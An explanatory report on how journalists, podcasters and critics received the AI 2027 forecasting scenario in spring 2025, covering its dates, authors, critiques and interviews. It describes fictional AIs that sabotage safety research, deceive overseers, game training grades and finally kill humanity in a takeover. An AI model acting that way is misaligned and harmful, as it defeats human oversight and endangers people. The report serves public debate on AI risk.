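# How the press received the AI 2027 scenario in April and May 2025

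## What AI 2027 said and how it was released

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story about the near future of artificial intelligence. The AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, published it online on 3 April 2025. In the story, AI systems take over the work of AI research during 2027, and by December they are far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. In one of its two endings, they kill almost everyone in 2030. The general press covered it immediately, and much of the later dispute over the coverage was about how sure the authors had been of the year in the title.

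The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a scenario forecast, a prediction told as one detailed story in which each step is the authors' best guess at what follows from the last. Forecasters usually give just an event, a date and a probability. The authors took their cue from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who, *AI 2027* notes, had all predicted AGI within five years. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost all intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Scott Alexander, one of the five authors, explained the scenario's purpose to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on launch day, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. He said people think dates like these are crazy because the chatbots they know do little more than a Google search, and he wanted the story to fill in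 the steps from those chatbots to the AI being predicted.

### The authors and an old blog post

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work on governance at OpenAI. He resigned in April 2024 because, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He also refused to sign a promise not to disparage OpenAI, which by his estimate meant giving up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth, according to The Decoder. The refusal became a national news story, and OpenAI dropped the condition. Alexander told Patel that this was a large part of why he joined the project. The refusal is good evidence that Kokotajlo is sincere, but it has no bearing on whether he is right about 2027.

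Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the forecasting programme at RAND, an American think tank. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group for AI safety, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and worked on the project as a volunteer. A sixth person, Jonas Vollmer, handled communications and operations, and the AI Futures Project's *About Us* adds that he helps manage Macroscopic Ventures, an AI venture fund. The fund had an early stake in Anthropic. Alexander cited the stake in his launch post as a forecasting success, but a reporter might have raised it as a possible conflict of interest.

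The case for taking Kokotajlo's dates seriously rested mostly on a blog post that journalists kept citing. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), published on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, described how AI would develop year by year up to 2026. Kokotajlo argued that most authors start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas he would start from the present and work forwards. The post anticipated chatbots that write out their reasoning before they answer, sweeping American controls on chip exports to China, and training runs costing $100 million.

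Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in his earlier predictions, but immediately took it back. Kokotajlo had predicted export controls in 2024, but they came in 2022. An AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not happen. On Patel's podcast, Kokotajlo told Alexander he was overdoing the praise.

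*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), the closest thing to an outside check, grades 35 predictions from the story's chapters for 2022 to 2024. It rates 19 as fully right, 9 as ambiguous or partly right, and 7 as wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from seven of nine predictions for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024, and the technical predictions were more accurate than the social ones. The grader spent about an hour on the work, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several grades after showing them to Lifland. Even so, getting about half right over three years is a strong result for a story that its author never presented as a list of separate predictions.

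The record of Kokotajlo's 2021 story is less useful for judging AI 2027 than it looks, because it covers the run-up but stops just where AI 2027 becomes extraordinary. Kokotajlo had meant to continue the 2021 story to superintelligence, but he told Patel that he "chickened out" at 2027, when AI began to automate AI research, and deleted the last chapter. He made a similar point in an interview with Clara Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He said that AI 2027 extended fewer years ahead but covered more technological upheaval, and that the old post's success should change a reader's opinion by some amount between zero and infinity.

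### The story

AI 2027 centres on OpenBrain, an invented company that stands in for whichever American laboratory leads. In 2025 its AI agents often make mistakes on errands, but OpenBrain uses them for its own research anyway, and by early 2026 its algorithms improve 50 percent faster than they would without AI help. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of its models. A month later OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of the best programmers faster and more cheaply, and it runs 200,000 copies. AI systems then do more and more of the research that improves AI, and progress accelerates, which people in the field call an intelligence explosion. By August the AI is better than every human at AI research, and in December it is superintelligent. Takeoff, the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, lasts about nine months, which is within the range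 of months to a few years that forecasters call "fast".

By September the newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it sabotages research that might reveal this. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to slow down, with China's best project two months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee decides against slowing down. Agent-4 builds successors that serve its own aims, and the United States and China agree to merge their AIs, neither side knowing that both are misaligned. In 2030, once robots can keep the economy running without people, the AI releases a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain spends a few months successfully switching to a safer way of building AI. Humans stay in charge, although Alexander expected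 that success would by default leave power with fewer than a hundred technology magnates and American officials.

The authors thought the race ending was more likely. Lifland told the podcaster Daniel Filan (2026), in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that they wrote a second ending partly because a single one might have made them look surer than they were. They also tried to write a good ending in which humanity had ample time to solve the problem, but could not make the politics believable. Extinction was far from a firm prediction, and they chose it because they needed a specific event for the story. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at under 50 percent, and recalled that many of the authors had been close to 50 percent when they wrote the story.

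### What the date meant

An AI timeline is a forecast of when some AI milestone will arrive. A careful timeline spreads its probability over many years and can be summarized by its mode, the single most likely date, or its median, the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. A footnote on the AI 2027 website explained that 2027 was roughly the authors' mode and that their medians were later.

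Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when the team began drafting and 2028 by publication, while Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Alexander subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and wrote that they kept 2027 because it was still the single year Kokotajlo thought most likely and because changing it would be annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about four-fifths of the futures they had in mind. The authors estimated the length of the takeoff separately. They described the scenario's pace as roughly their median and thought that five times slower or five times faster was plausible.

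A few weeks after launch, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* gave the best defence of calling 2027 the likeliest year for AGI while expecting AGI to come later. It was a reply to a blogger called Yitzi, whose rival scenario had a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The AI Futures Project answered that if three such shocks each have a 30 percent chance, each will probably not happen, so an author who keeps choosing the likeliest outcome leaves all three out.

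If the three shocks are independent and each has a 30 percent chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, and the chance of at least one is about 66 percent. The smooth path is still the most likely single path. A crash with no war or unrest, for example, has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or less than 15 percent. An author can therefore honestly present the smooth path as the most likely one and still think there is a two-in-three chance that something will delay it.

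The 66 percent figure assumes that the shocks are independent. A war over Taiwan would probably make the stock market fall too, and the more correlated the shocks are, the lower the figure, falling towards 30 percent in the extreme case. The 30 percent figures were also illustrations, not estimates. But the direction of the effect is right, and it applies to more than delays. Lifland gave Filan the example of a wild event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. Over two years it is slightly more likely than not to happen, but a story that picks the most likely outcome every month will never include it. He thought the finished scenario probably had too few such events.

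Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole less likely to come true as written. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals that AI 2027 assigns to its AIs. The authors stood behind the broad outline, which included the rough timing and pace of events, misalignment, and government involvement. They added specific months and plot twists to make that outline concrete.

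In the foreword to its PDF edition, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) admitted that "much of this is guesswork" and called superintelligence by the end of the decade "strikingly plausible", but gave no median. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after launch, the team added a plain statement to the website's foreword that 2027 had been their modal year and that they did not know when AGI would arrive. Lifland conceded to Filan that the name had helped to focus attention on the date more than the team had expected.

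### A forecast made to be read

AI 2027 took more than a year to produce. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined around the middle of that year. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games about the development of AGI. Players have included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff, and some journalists, so a few reporters knew the premise firsthand. More than a hundred people commented on drafts.

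Alexander told Patel that the scenario was a giant spreadsheet when he first saw it. He rewrote several drafts from October 2024 onward, and Lifland thinks he probably contributed a great deal to the project's success given how much less time he spent on it than the others. The website's credit line reads "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". Lightcone Infrastructure, a Californian nonprofit, built the site, where a panel beside the text shows figures for computing power, money and the speed of AI research that change as the reader scrolls. Kokotajlo told Patel that the team had chosen a website partly because it allowed such gadgets.

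AI 2027 had research supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. By Lifland's account, the team largely did the modelling for computing power and the AIs' goals first, then based the story on the results. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, when moving the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, and they served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. The date in the title began as Kokotajlo's own median estimate, and the published model came afterwards.

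The group planned the release carefully. Kevin Roose of the New York Times visited them the week before. On the day of the release, Patel published a conversation of more than two and a half hours with Kokotajlo and Alexander. It was Alexander's first podcast. He wrote that he hoped his celebrity would get people to listen to Kokotajlo, and compared himself to the concerned Hollywood actor who appears beside a famine expert. Patel said he had come in sceptical. He argued that every step since the first coding assistants had proved harder than the strongest optimists expected, and that call centre workers still had their jobs. Kokotajlo answered that most people who follow the field had expected progress to be slower than it was. Alexander cited Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where he recalled the expected date moving from about 2050 to 2030 in five years. He also told listeners that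 "the median outcome for a forecast like this is being totally humiliated".

The team offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed the story, and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario. They also invited sceptics to bet. Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the site and the team had confirmed two bets. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028. That is 21 months later than in the story, but Lifland's median for the milestone was 2030, so by his forecast the team was more likely to lose than win. Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than the 2021 post. In April 2028 he wins $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong, so the team needs only a one-in-nine chance of winning to break even. The project's blog post about the bets described Kokotajlo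 as giving the money away.

The team received many more offers to bet, but most were effectively the same bet on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. The team asked for bets on something else.

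## April 2025: the first New York Times report and the coverage that followed

The first press report came out on 3 April, the same day as the website. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, wrote it after visiting the authors' office in Berkeley, California, and newspapers abroad soon reprinted it. The Malaysian reprint, The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), opens with a scene set in 2027, in which Chinese spies have stolen America's AI secrets, the White House is rushing to retaliate, and engineers at a leading lab discover that their models have started to deceive them. Readers learn only in the second paragraph that a nonprofit imagined all this. Roose called the scenario "rigorously researched science fiction".

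Kokotajlo sketched the forecast's four milestones for Roose on a whiteboard. If current trends held, he said, AI would be a superhuman coder in early 2027 and, by the middle of the year, a superhuman AI researcher able to direct teams of AI coders and make discoveries. In late 2027 or early 2028, it would know more than people do about building advanced AI and could automate its own development, and superintelligence would follow soon after. Roose added that AI tools at the time could barely order a burrito without getting stuck.

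Roose did not tell readers that the authors' median dates were later than 2027. He wrote that they expected AI to surpass human intelligence in the next two to three years, although Lifland's median for AGI was six years away. Kokotajlo was partly to blame, because he told Roose that the group predicted AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". The article's only caveats about the date were "or so" and "if current trends hold". Kokotajlo was more careful eight days later on *Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama* (2025), an episode of Hard Fork, the New York Times podcast that Roose hosts with Casey Newton. There he gave only a 50 percent chance that the first of the four milestones, the superhuman coder, would arrive by the end of 2027. The chance of passing all four by then must be lower, so he thought the prediction in the newspaper would probably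 miss its date.

The article also described the scenario as ending in late 2027, with Agent-4 threatening to go rogue, and left out both endings, including the one in which AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Extinction came up only when Roose asked what 2030 would look like if things went badly, and Kokotajlo replied that perhaps the sky would be full of pollution and the people would be dead. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, complained about this sort of omission in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* on 9 April. He wrote that coverage was burying the main point, that the authors saw a strong chance of everyone being effectively dead within six years. Harms named no outlet, but his complaint fits Roose's article well.

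Roose reported that Kokotajlo had told him the year before that he saw a 70 percent chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. The estimate had no date and included disasters short of extinction, so it was not the probability of anything in AI 2027. Roose cited it as evidence that some of the group's views were extreme, and alongside it he mentioned Kokotajlo's and Lifland's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has warned about AI for years. Readers could fairly want to know both things, but neither helps them judge whether a superhuman coder will exist in 2027. Roose also noted, in the group's favour, that some of Silicon Valley's largest companies were planning for a world beyond AGI and that other crazy-seeming predictions about AI had come true.

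The only outside expert in the article was Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He said he was all for forecasts, but that this one did not seem grounded in scientific evidence or in how AI was developing. Roose reported no reasons for this view and did not mention the research supplements, so readers could not weigh the objection.

Kokotajlo answered Farhadi on 15 April, on the podcast of Lawfare, an American publication about law and national security (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*). He asked whether anyone could point to another scenario remotely as good, then referred critics to the research on the website and the prizes for objections. His question was a weak answer, since a forecast can be the best of its kind and still lack good evidence. Earlier in the interview he had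 given a better answer, based on tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR had begun giving AI systems computer chips and eight hours to make progress on an engineering problem, and Kokotajlo said that on current trends they would do such work reliably within a year or two. He conceded that a system that aced these tests would probably still fall short of a superhuman coder.

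Roose agreed that powerful AI was coming soon, but he was not convinced that superhuman coders would automatically pick up the other skills needed for general intelligence, and he distrusted forecasts of smooth exponential progress with no major bottlenecks. He also worried that a dramatic story would leave out duller outcomes, such as AI that behaves well and causes little trouble. He still thought this kind of forecasting was worth doing.

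### Podcasts, reprints and the first audience figures

On Hard Fork, Roose relayed more criticism than he had printed. The people he called most often reacted with disbelief, and one prominent AI researcher had thought the scenario was an April Fool's joke. Kokotajlo replied, "Go write your own damn scenario then." He argued that any scenario that reaches superintelligence by 2030 will sound outlandish, and that one that sounds normal has to assume AI progress stalls. He accepted that progress could stall but did not think this was the most likely outcome.

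Roose also read out an email from David Autor, an MIT economist. Autor thought language models were a supercharged version of one part of human thinking, and that boosting it would not supply the missing parts. "I just don't believe that swimming faster and faster allows you to fly," he wrote. Kokotajlo agreed, and said that in the story the superhuman coder is not yet AGI and several new approaches to building AI must follow. Kokotajlo's reply answers the charge that AI 2027 simply scales up chatbots, but leaves open whether automated coders could find those approaches within months, which Roose also doubted.

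Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, had argued on X that a vivid story of disaster could help bring the disaster about. Kokotajlo said he had worried about this since the project began. He recalled that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had credited the AI doomsayer Eliezer Yudkowsky with speeding up the arrival of AGI by drawing attention to it. Kokotajlo thought private negotiation was bound to fail, so he was betting that enough people would respond well to a public warning.

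The statistician Nate Silver and the writer Maria Konnikova devoted an episode of their podcast, Risky Business, to the scenario on 17 April. In *Will AI Radically Change the World by 2027?* (2025), Konnikova told listeners that the dates came with a range and might be early or late, and Silver described the story as "kind of like a modal scenario". They also described both endings. Their account of the timing and outcome was more accurate than Roose's. Silver disclosed that he had commented on a draft of the scenario.

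The two hosts argued longest over whether AI could manipulate people. Silver thought people would discount what an AI told them, as poker players ignore a chatty opponent. Konnikova, who has spent time with con artists, said the best ones never seem to be persuading anyone. She added that an AI could sway a reader just by how it summarized a report. The AI Futures Project replied that its broad forecast did not depend on the answer.

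Kokotajlo also appeared on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's programme. Blaze Media, which Beck founded, published a write-up of the interview, *‘Permanent dystopia’* (2025), which opens by describing a "reckless race" between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and their rivals to build what may soon be an "army of geniuses". India's Financial Express ran Roose's article on 5 April as *A Leading AI Lab Predicts the Forthcoming Gloom* (Roose, 2025). The AI Futures Project, which the headline calls a lab, does not build AI.

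The figure of almost a million website visitors comes from the AI Futures Project itself, which also reported that 166,000 people had watched the Patel interview. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, repeated the project's rough figure of a million when it later introduced Kokotajlo on its podcast. A visit is also weak evidence that someone read the scenario, which is 71 pages long as a PDF. Lifland had written down forecasts of the reception beforehand, and he told Frazier and colleagues that views on Twitter were at about the 70th or 75th percentile of what he expected.

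### The story in Chinese

Researchers who searched Chinese news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs found nine items about AI 2027, mostly from 4 to 7 April. The most prominent was an article that appeared less than a day after the launch, first on the messaging platform WeChat, then on Sina Finance, a large financial site, and The Paper, a news outlet. Its headline said that superintelligence would take over the world in 2027 and that humans would become "NPCs", background characters in a video game.

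The article's timeline left out everything about China, including the theft of an American model and the race between the two countries, which is the main reason anyone in the story takes risks with Agent-4. The AI 2027 website stayed open to readers in China, so a cautious writer or editor may have made the cuts, but nobody outside can tell whether an official asked for them. Other writers with fewer readers were bolder. One blogger, who labelled the scenario a science fiction article, retold the model theft and mentioned Taiwan in a post that had 24 views by 18 April.

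The big article closed with Farhadi's criticism, Roose's doubts and Kokotajlo's 70 percent estimate. Farhadi had made his remark to Roose, so the writer must have drawn on the New York Times report, directly or at second hand. Several items also said the 71-page document had 76 pages, a mistake that probably spread by copying. The nine items were therefore not all based on independent readings of AI 2027.

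Most of them reached very few people. One video walkthrough had 105 views, and a 46-minute excerpt of the Patel interview with Chinese subtitles had 844. The excerpt ended before the discussion of the race with China and misalignment. The exception was a thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, which had 155,480 views and at least 36 answers. Many people there had evidently read the English original, and a common complaint was that it cast China as the villain. Some suspected that the authors wanted to influence American policy more than to forecast technology. Sina Finance and The Paper have large audiences, but it is unknown how many people read the article there.

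### What the specialists argued about

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (Newman, 2025), a post by the software engineer and blogger Steve Newman, made Roose's point about bottlenecks more precisely. Newman explained that the scenario's takeoff estimate began with guesses about how long each step would take with human researchers and no extra computing power: 3.4 years from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, 19 years from there to a superintelligent AI researcher, and another 95 years to full superintelligence. The estimate then assumed that AI would speed up the work by 5 times at the first milestone, 25 at the second, 250 at the third and 2,000 at the last, which reduced more than a century of research to about a year.

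Newman objected that such speedups are possible only if almost every part of the work gets faster. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Suppose 95 percent of research runs 250 times faster and the other 5 percent does not speed up. A project that used to take 100 days now needs 5 days for the unchanged part and 0.38 days (95/250) for the rest, so it runs only about 19 times faster. In Newman's own example, AI gives no help with just 1 percent of the work, so progress can never be more than 100 times faster.

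Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the milestones rule this out by definition. A superhuman AI researcher is better than the best human at the whole job, including any part that would otherwise slow it down, so none of the work stays at human speed. Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (Newman, 2025), where he said he had read "AI researcher" too narrowly and withdrew the objection in its original form.

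But under this definition, developers must still master the hard tasks before they reach the milestone, without a superhuman AI researcher to help. Newman drew the same conclusion and said he might now expect the early milestones to take longer. He still found the largest speedups hard to believe, though he said his intuition could be wrong. Even one commenter who defended the model against him thought its speedups were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long, which on balance meant a slower takeoff.

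Greenblatt thought the serious bottleneck was computing power, because AI researchers have to run experiments and chips are limited. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* made the most detailed case for this. In the scenario, OpenBrain has about 5 million top-end chips for experiments in March 2027, or 25 for each of its 200,000 automated coders. The reviewer thought this was a poor way to divide the budget, since researchers at real laboratories already have more ideas than they can test. One of them, Sholto Douglas, had estimated that Google's Gemini programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the computing power. The reviewer expected superhuman coders to make research between 1.2 and 3 times faster, compared with 5 times in AI 2027.

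The authors answered that such coders would waste fewer chips by catching bugs early and watching experiments overnight. The reviewer asked why companies had not already hired people to do this if the savings were so large. Greenblatt thought that later AIs, with much better judgement about which experiments to run, might get over 100 times more out of the same chips. He guessed that the best employee at an AI company gets about ten times as much out of its chips as the median one, and extended that gap well beyond the human range. He called the extrapolation naive but thought it reasonable because he saw no sign of the gains slowing down among humans, though nobody in the exchange had a measurement that could settle the matter.

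A second dispute was over how much test scores show about an AI's ability to do real work. Philip, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, expected AI to score very well on coding tests well before it became a good coder. Lifland replied, in an exchange that the AI Futures Project reprinted, that the timelines forecast already allowed for this gap. Philip still objected that specialist companies will guard some of the knowledge they own, and that an AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time is useless for jobs that need 99 percent. The forecast does include the gap, but Lifland's estimates of its size were very wide. Inference Magazine noted that his 80 percent range for the time needed to make the coder fast and cheap enough ran from one month to four years. The scenario doesn't show this range because it gives a single date, March 2027, for the coder's arrival.

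Peter Johnson, posting on Reddit and the forum LessWrong, found a more awkward problem in one of the timelines forecast's two methods. The method extended METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months, and assumed each doubling would come faster than the last. Johnson complained that this assumption outweighed everything else, so even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years.

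For example, if the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, an unlimited number of doublings fits into 6/0.1, or 60 months, so the curve becomes infinite within five years whatever its starting value.

The AI Futures Project conceded that it had built this part in a "quick-and-dirty way" and should make clearer how much the assumption affected the results. It defended accelerating progress as a real possibility for current AI and said it had relied more on its other method, which adds up the gaps between tests and real work. Johnson's objection applies much less to that method, but the method depends on the loose estimates that Philip was questioning. The criticism weakened the published justification for the date more than the date itself, which had started as Kokotajlo's own estimate before the model existed.

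Other critics thought the story made the world too orderly. On Risky Business, Silver complained mainly that it had too little politics, and he noted that Trump's name did not appear. He said he would bet money against nanobots and brain uploading arriving on the story's schedule, partly because America takes so long to build even a subway station. Harms, who admired the scenario, doubted that the Trump administration would be as predictable as the fictional one. He also expected several companies to stay almost level in the race, whereas AI 2027 has one clear leader. The AI Futures Project answered that during an intelligence explosion even a short lead in time becomes a large lead in ability. It also cited the Trump administration's recent turn against selling certain AI chips to China as a sign that good advice sometimes had an effect.

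Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, calculated that the tariffs then dominating political news could make an advanced AI data centre 15 to 17 percent more expensive. The AI Futures Project replied that the computing power behind the largest AI models was growing about fourfold a year. Growth at that pace makes up for a 17 percent rise in costs in about six weeks, so tariffs alone could hardly justify sceptics' longer timelines. The project agreed that a full recession might matter more.

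Harms expected things to go only slightly slower than in the story, but stressed that nobody involved was more than 95 percent sure of transformative AI within twenty years. He predicted that people would look back on AI 2027 and call it too fast, because some unlikely event it had left out would happen. He wished AI 2027 had put that warning somewhere more visible than a footnote.

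## May 2025: the Douthat interview, the vice president and the sceptics

On 15 May the New York Times covered AI 2027 again, this time in its opinion section. Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist, interviewed Kokotajlo on his new podcast, Interesting Times, and the newspaper published an edited transcript under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination" and the subheading "Losing your job may be the best-case scenario". Douthat (2025) opened *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* by telling listeners that "some kind of machine god" might be with them by 2027.

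Kokotajlo qualified this before describing the forecast. He said the scenario was a best guess with a lot of uncertainty, and that his current guess was "more like 2028 instead of 2027". Douthat joked that this gave human civilization an extra year. 2028 was already Kokotajlo's median when the scenario came out, though his remark sounded like a revision. The first few minutes of the interview gave a better account of the date than Roose had given in April, but the headline gave a worse one.

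### Jobs, robots and permits

Kokotajlo expected programmers to lose their jobs first, because AI companies were concentrating on automating code, and he agreed with Douthat that most other jobs would be safe for about 18 months after that. Douthat asked how mass unemployment could make a society richer. Kokotajlo answered that each company that replaces a worker with a cheaper AI saves money and can lower its prices, so the economy booms. In the past, people who lost their jobs to machines found new kinds of work. He thought AGI would prevent this, since it could do the new jobs too. He imagined that people would protest and that companies and governments would buy them off with handouts.

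Douthat was most sceptical about robots. Douthat, who had written about zoning, pointed out that a superintelligence with a perfect design for a robot plumber would still need land and supply chains, which people control. He would bet on five to ten years between the design and "tons and tons of factories". Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected the process to go much faster. In AI 2027 the government sets up special economic zones with no red tape. Kokotajlo asked Douthat to imagine a president whose AIs say they can transform the economy in one year without regulations or in ten years with them, while China presses ahead.

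He also cited the Second World War, when the United States converted car factories to bomber production within a couple of years. He argued that superintelligences would organize the work better than people did, so they might convert car factories to robot production in about six months. The wartime example is useful evidence of how fast industry can change when a government insists. But the wartime government was not putting its own workforce out of a job, and Douthat had just described future crowds of unemployed plumbers protesting outside the zones.

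Kokotajlo later gave a stronger reply, saying that the delay might not matter much. If building the robot economy took five years, the AIs could spend all that time deceiving a White House that thought everything was going well. People would have five years instead of one to turn the situation around, but it would still be unclear how they would do it. This reply makes the danger less dependent on fast construction, but it doesn't support the scenario's dates.

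Douthat also raised a doubt about demand: people might prefer a human plumber even if a robot was somewhat better. He said he would keep hiring a human research assistant, although the best AI models might already be better in some ways. Kokotajlo replied that this was hard to predict, but that his team still guessed things would go about as fast as in AI 2027.

### Deception and power

Kokotajlo explained misalignment by comparing an AI to a call centre worker who seems to want to solve the caller's problem but may care more about whatever determines their pay. In AI 2027, developers grade AIs on how impressive the AIs' research is and add some honesty training, which works poorly because the developers can punish only the lies they catch. The AIs therefore learn to succeed and to appear good. When researchers notice warning signs, the company can choose a quick fix that hides the problem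 or a thorough one that solves it. Douthat took listeners through both endings, which Roose had left out, and compared the AI's killing of humanity to a gardener getting rid of rabbits.

Douthat then asked about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots produce. The Times had recently reported that some of the newest models were better at mathematics or physics but made things up more often, and he asked whether such trade-offs would limit how far AI could go. Kokotajlo said that most hallucinations were simple mistakes, and that he used the word "lies" only where there was evidence that the AI knew a statement was false. He accepted that there would be obstacles on the path to superintelligence. One that interested him more was that AIs were learning to earn high marks in training without doing what their developers wanted. He was glad this was already happening, because companies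 still had a couple of years to find a real fix. This was a good answer about safety but largely didn't address Douthat's question about unreliable AI.

Douthat argued that the whole scenario assumes a sufficiently capable intelligence can do almost anything. He said an AI that sells Coca-Cola slightly better than an advertising agency is impressive but cannot take control of a democracy. Kokotajlo agreed completely. He said he and his co-authors had asked how much real power each ability would bring, and he gave the wartime factories as an example. Readers can therefore dispute each estimate separately, and someone who doubts the forecast about robots can still accept the one about coding.

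Even the better ending worried Kokotajlo. Dictators today depend on their people for wealth and soldiers, so they have some reason to treat them decently. He thought that within about ten years nearly all wealth and military force would probably come from superintelligences and their robots, which would remove that reason. By default, the heads of one to three companies would command these systems until the White House forced its way in, and the result would be something like an oligarchy. He hoped instead for an arrangement like the American army, which has a strict hierarchy but answers to elected politicians.

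Douthat and Kokotajlo also discussed consciousness. Douthat suspected that an AI able to step back from its own thinking would be more likely to develop ideas about its cosmic destiny and wipe people out. Kokotajlo, who trained as a philosopher, answered that if consciousness means the ability to reflect on one's own mistakes, companies will train AIs to have it, because difficult work requires it. He thought most philosophers would say such AIs probably have real experiences too, but called the question controversial.

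Douthat (2025) gave his own view the next day in *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?*, published in the newspaper's opinion newsletter. He wrote that he was not moving his family to a bunker in Alaska, but gave three reasons to take the forecast seriously. First, bold predictions about AI, including Kokotajlo's from 2021, had recently been better guides than cautious ones. Second, slower progress would still bring milder forms of the same problems, such as a growing sense of human obsolescence and the risk of a major accident. Third, many of the rich and powerful people building AI held similarly radical beliefs, which was worth knowing even if they were deluded.

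The point about slower progress is the most useful because it does not depend on the 2027 date. AI executives' beliefs are a good reason for a newspaper to cover the forecast, but weak evidence that it is right.

### A reader in the White House

Douthat's next guest was JD Vance, the American vice president, whom he met in Rome the day after Pope Leo XIV's inauguration. In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, published on 21 May, Douthat (2025) called Vance a point person for the administration on AI and mentioned that his last guest had prophesied "imminent AI-driven doom". Vance had not listened to the podcast, but said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He did not name AI 2027 or say what he thought of it.

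Vance's other answers suggest that the scenario had not changed his view of the economy. He said that people had expected cash machines to put bank tellers out of work, yet there were now more tellers than before, doing slightly different jobs. He expected AI to help truck drivers work better hours. Douthat observed that this assumed a fairly slow pace of change, and Vance agreed. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had told Douthat that AGI would take the new jobs too. Vance worried more about teenagers growing attached to chatbots designed to hook them, and about a world in which no bank account was secure.

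Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He added that the government was not equipped to give full moral leadership on AI and that he hoped the Church would.

Some people who followed the debate over AI 2027 thought this answer showed that the scenario had backfired. Its authors wanted officials to take a slowdown seriously, but had written a thriller about an arms race, and the vice president seemed to have come away thinking that a pause would let China win. Others thought that getting a vice president to discuss a pause at all was a remarkable success for a single piece of writing. They argued that American officials had talked about beating China in technology for years before AI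 2027, so the surprise was that Vance did not dismiss a pause.

The exchange is weak evidence for either reading, because both the pause and the arms race were in Douthat's question. Vance might have answered the same way without having read AI 2027. But he did not address the scenario's main warning. He feared that China would control the winning AI, while in the race ending neither government controls its AI and both lose. In the slowdown ending, the United States slows down for a few months and still comes out ahead.

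### The sceptics

On 16 May, the day after the Kokotajlo interview, the Times ran a news report headlined "Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Anytime Soon". The UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Radically unpredictable times* (2025), a post on the lab's website, linked to the two pieces as "back-to-back radically contrastive articles". The Times gave readers both sides within two days, but in separate articles, so neither side had to answer the other.

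A Times reporter, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*, was answering predictions like Sam Altman's that AGI could arrive within a few years. Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, said current systems just predict the next word or pixel, which is very different from what people do. More than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, thought the methods behind today's AI were unlikely to lead to AGI. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker called the systems "very impressive gadgets" and warned against magical thinking. The Times concluded that AGI needs at least one big new idea, which might come tomorrow but would then take years to develop.

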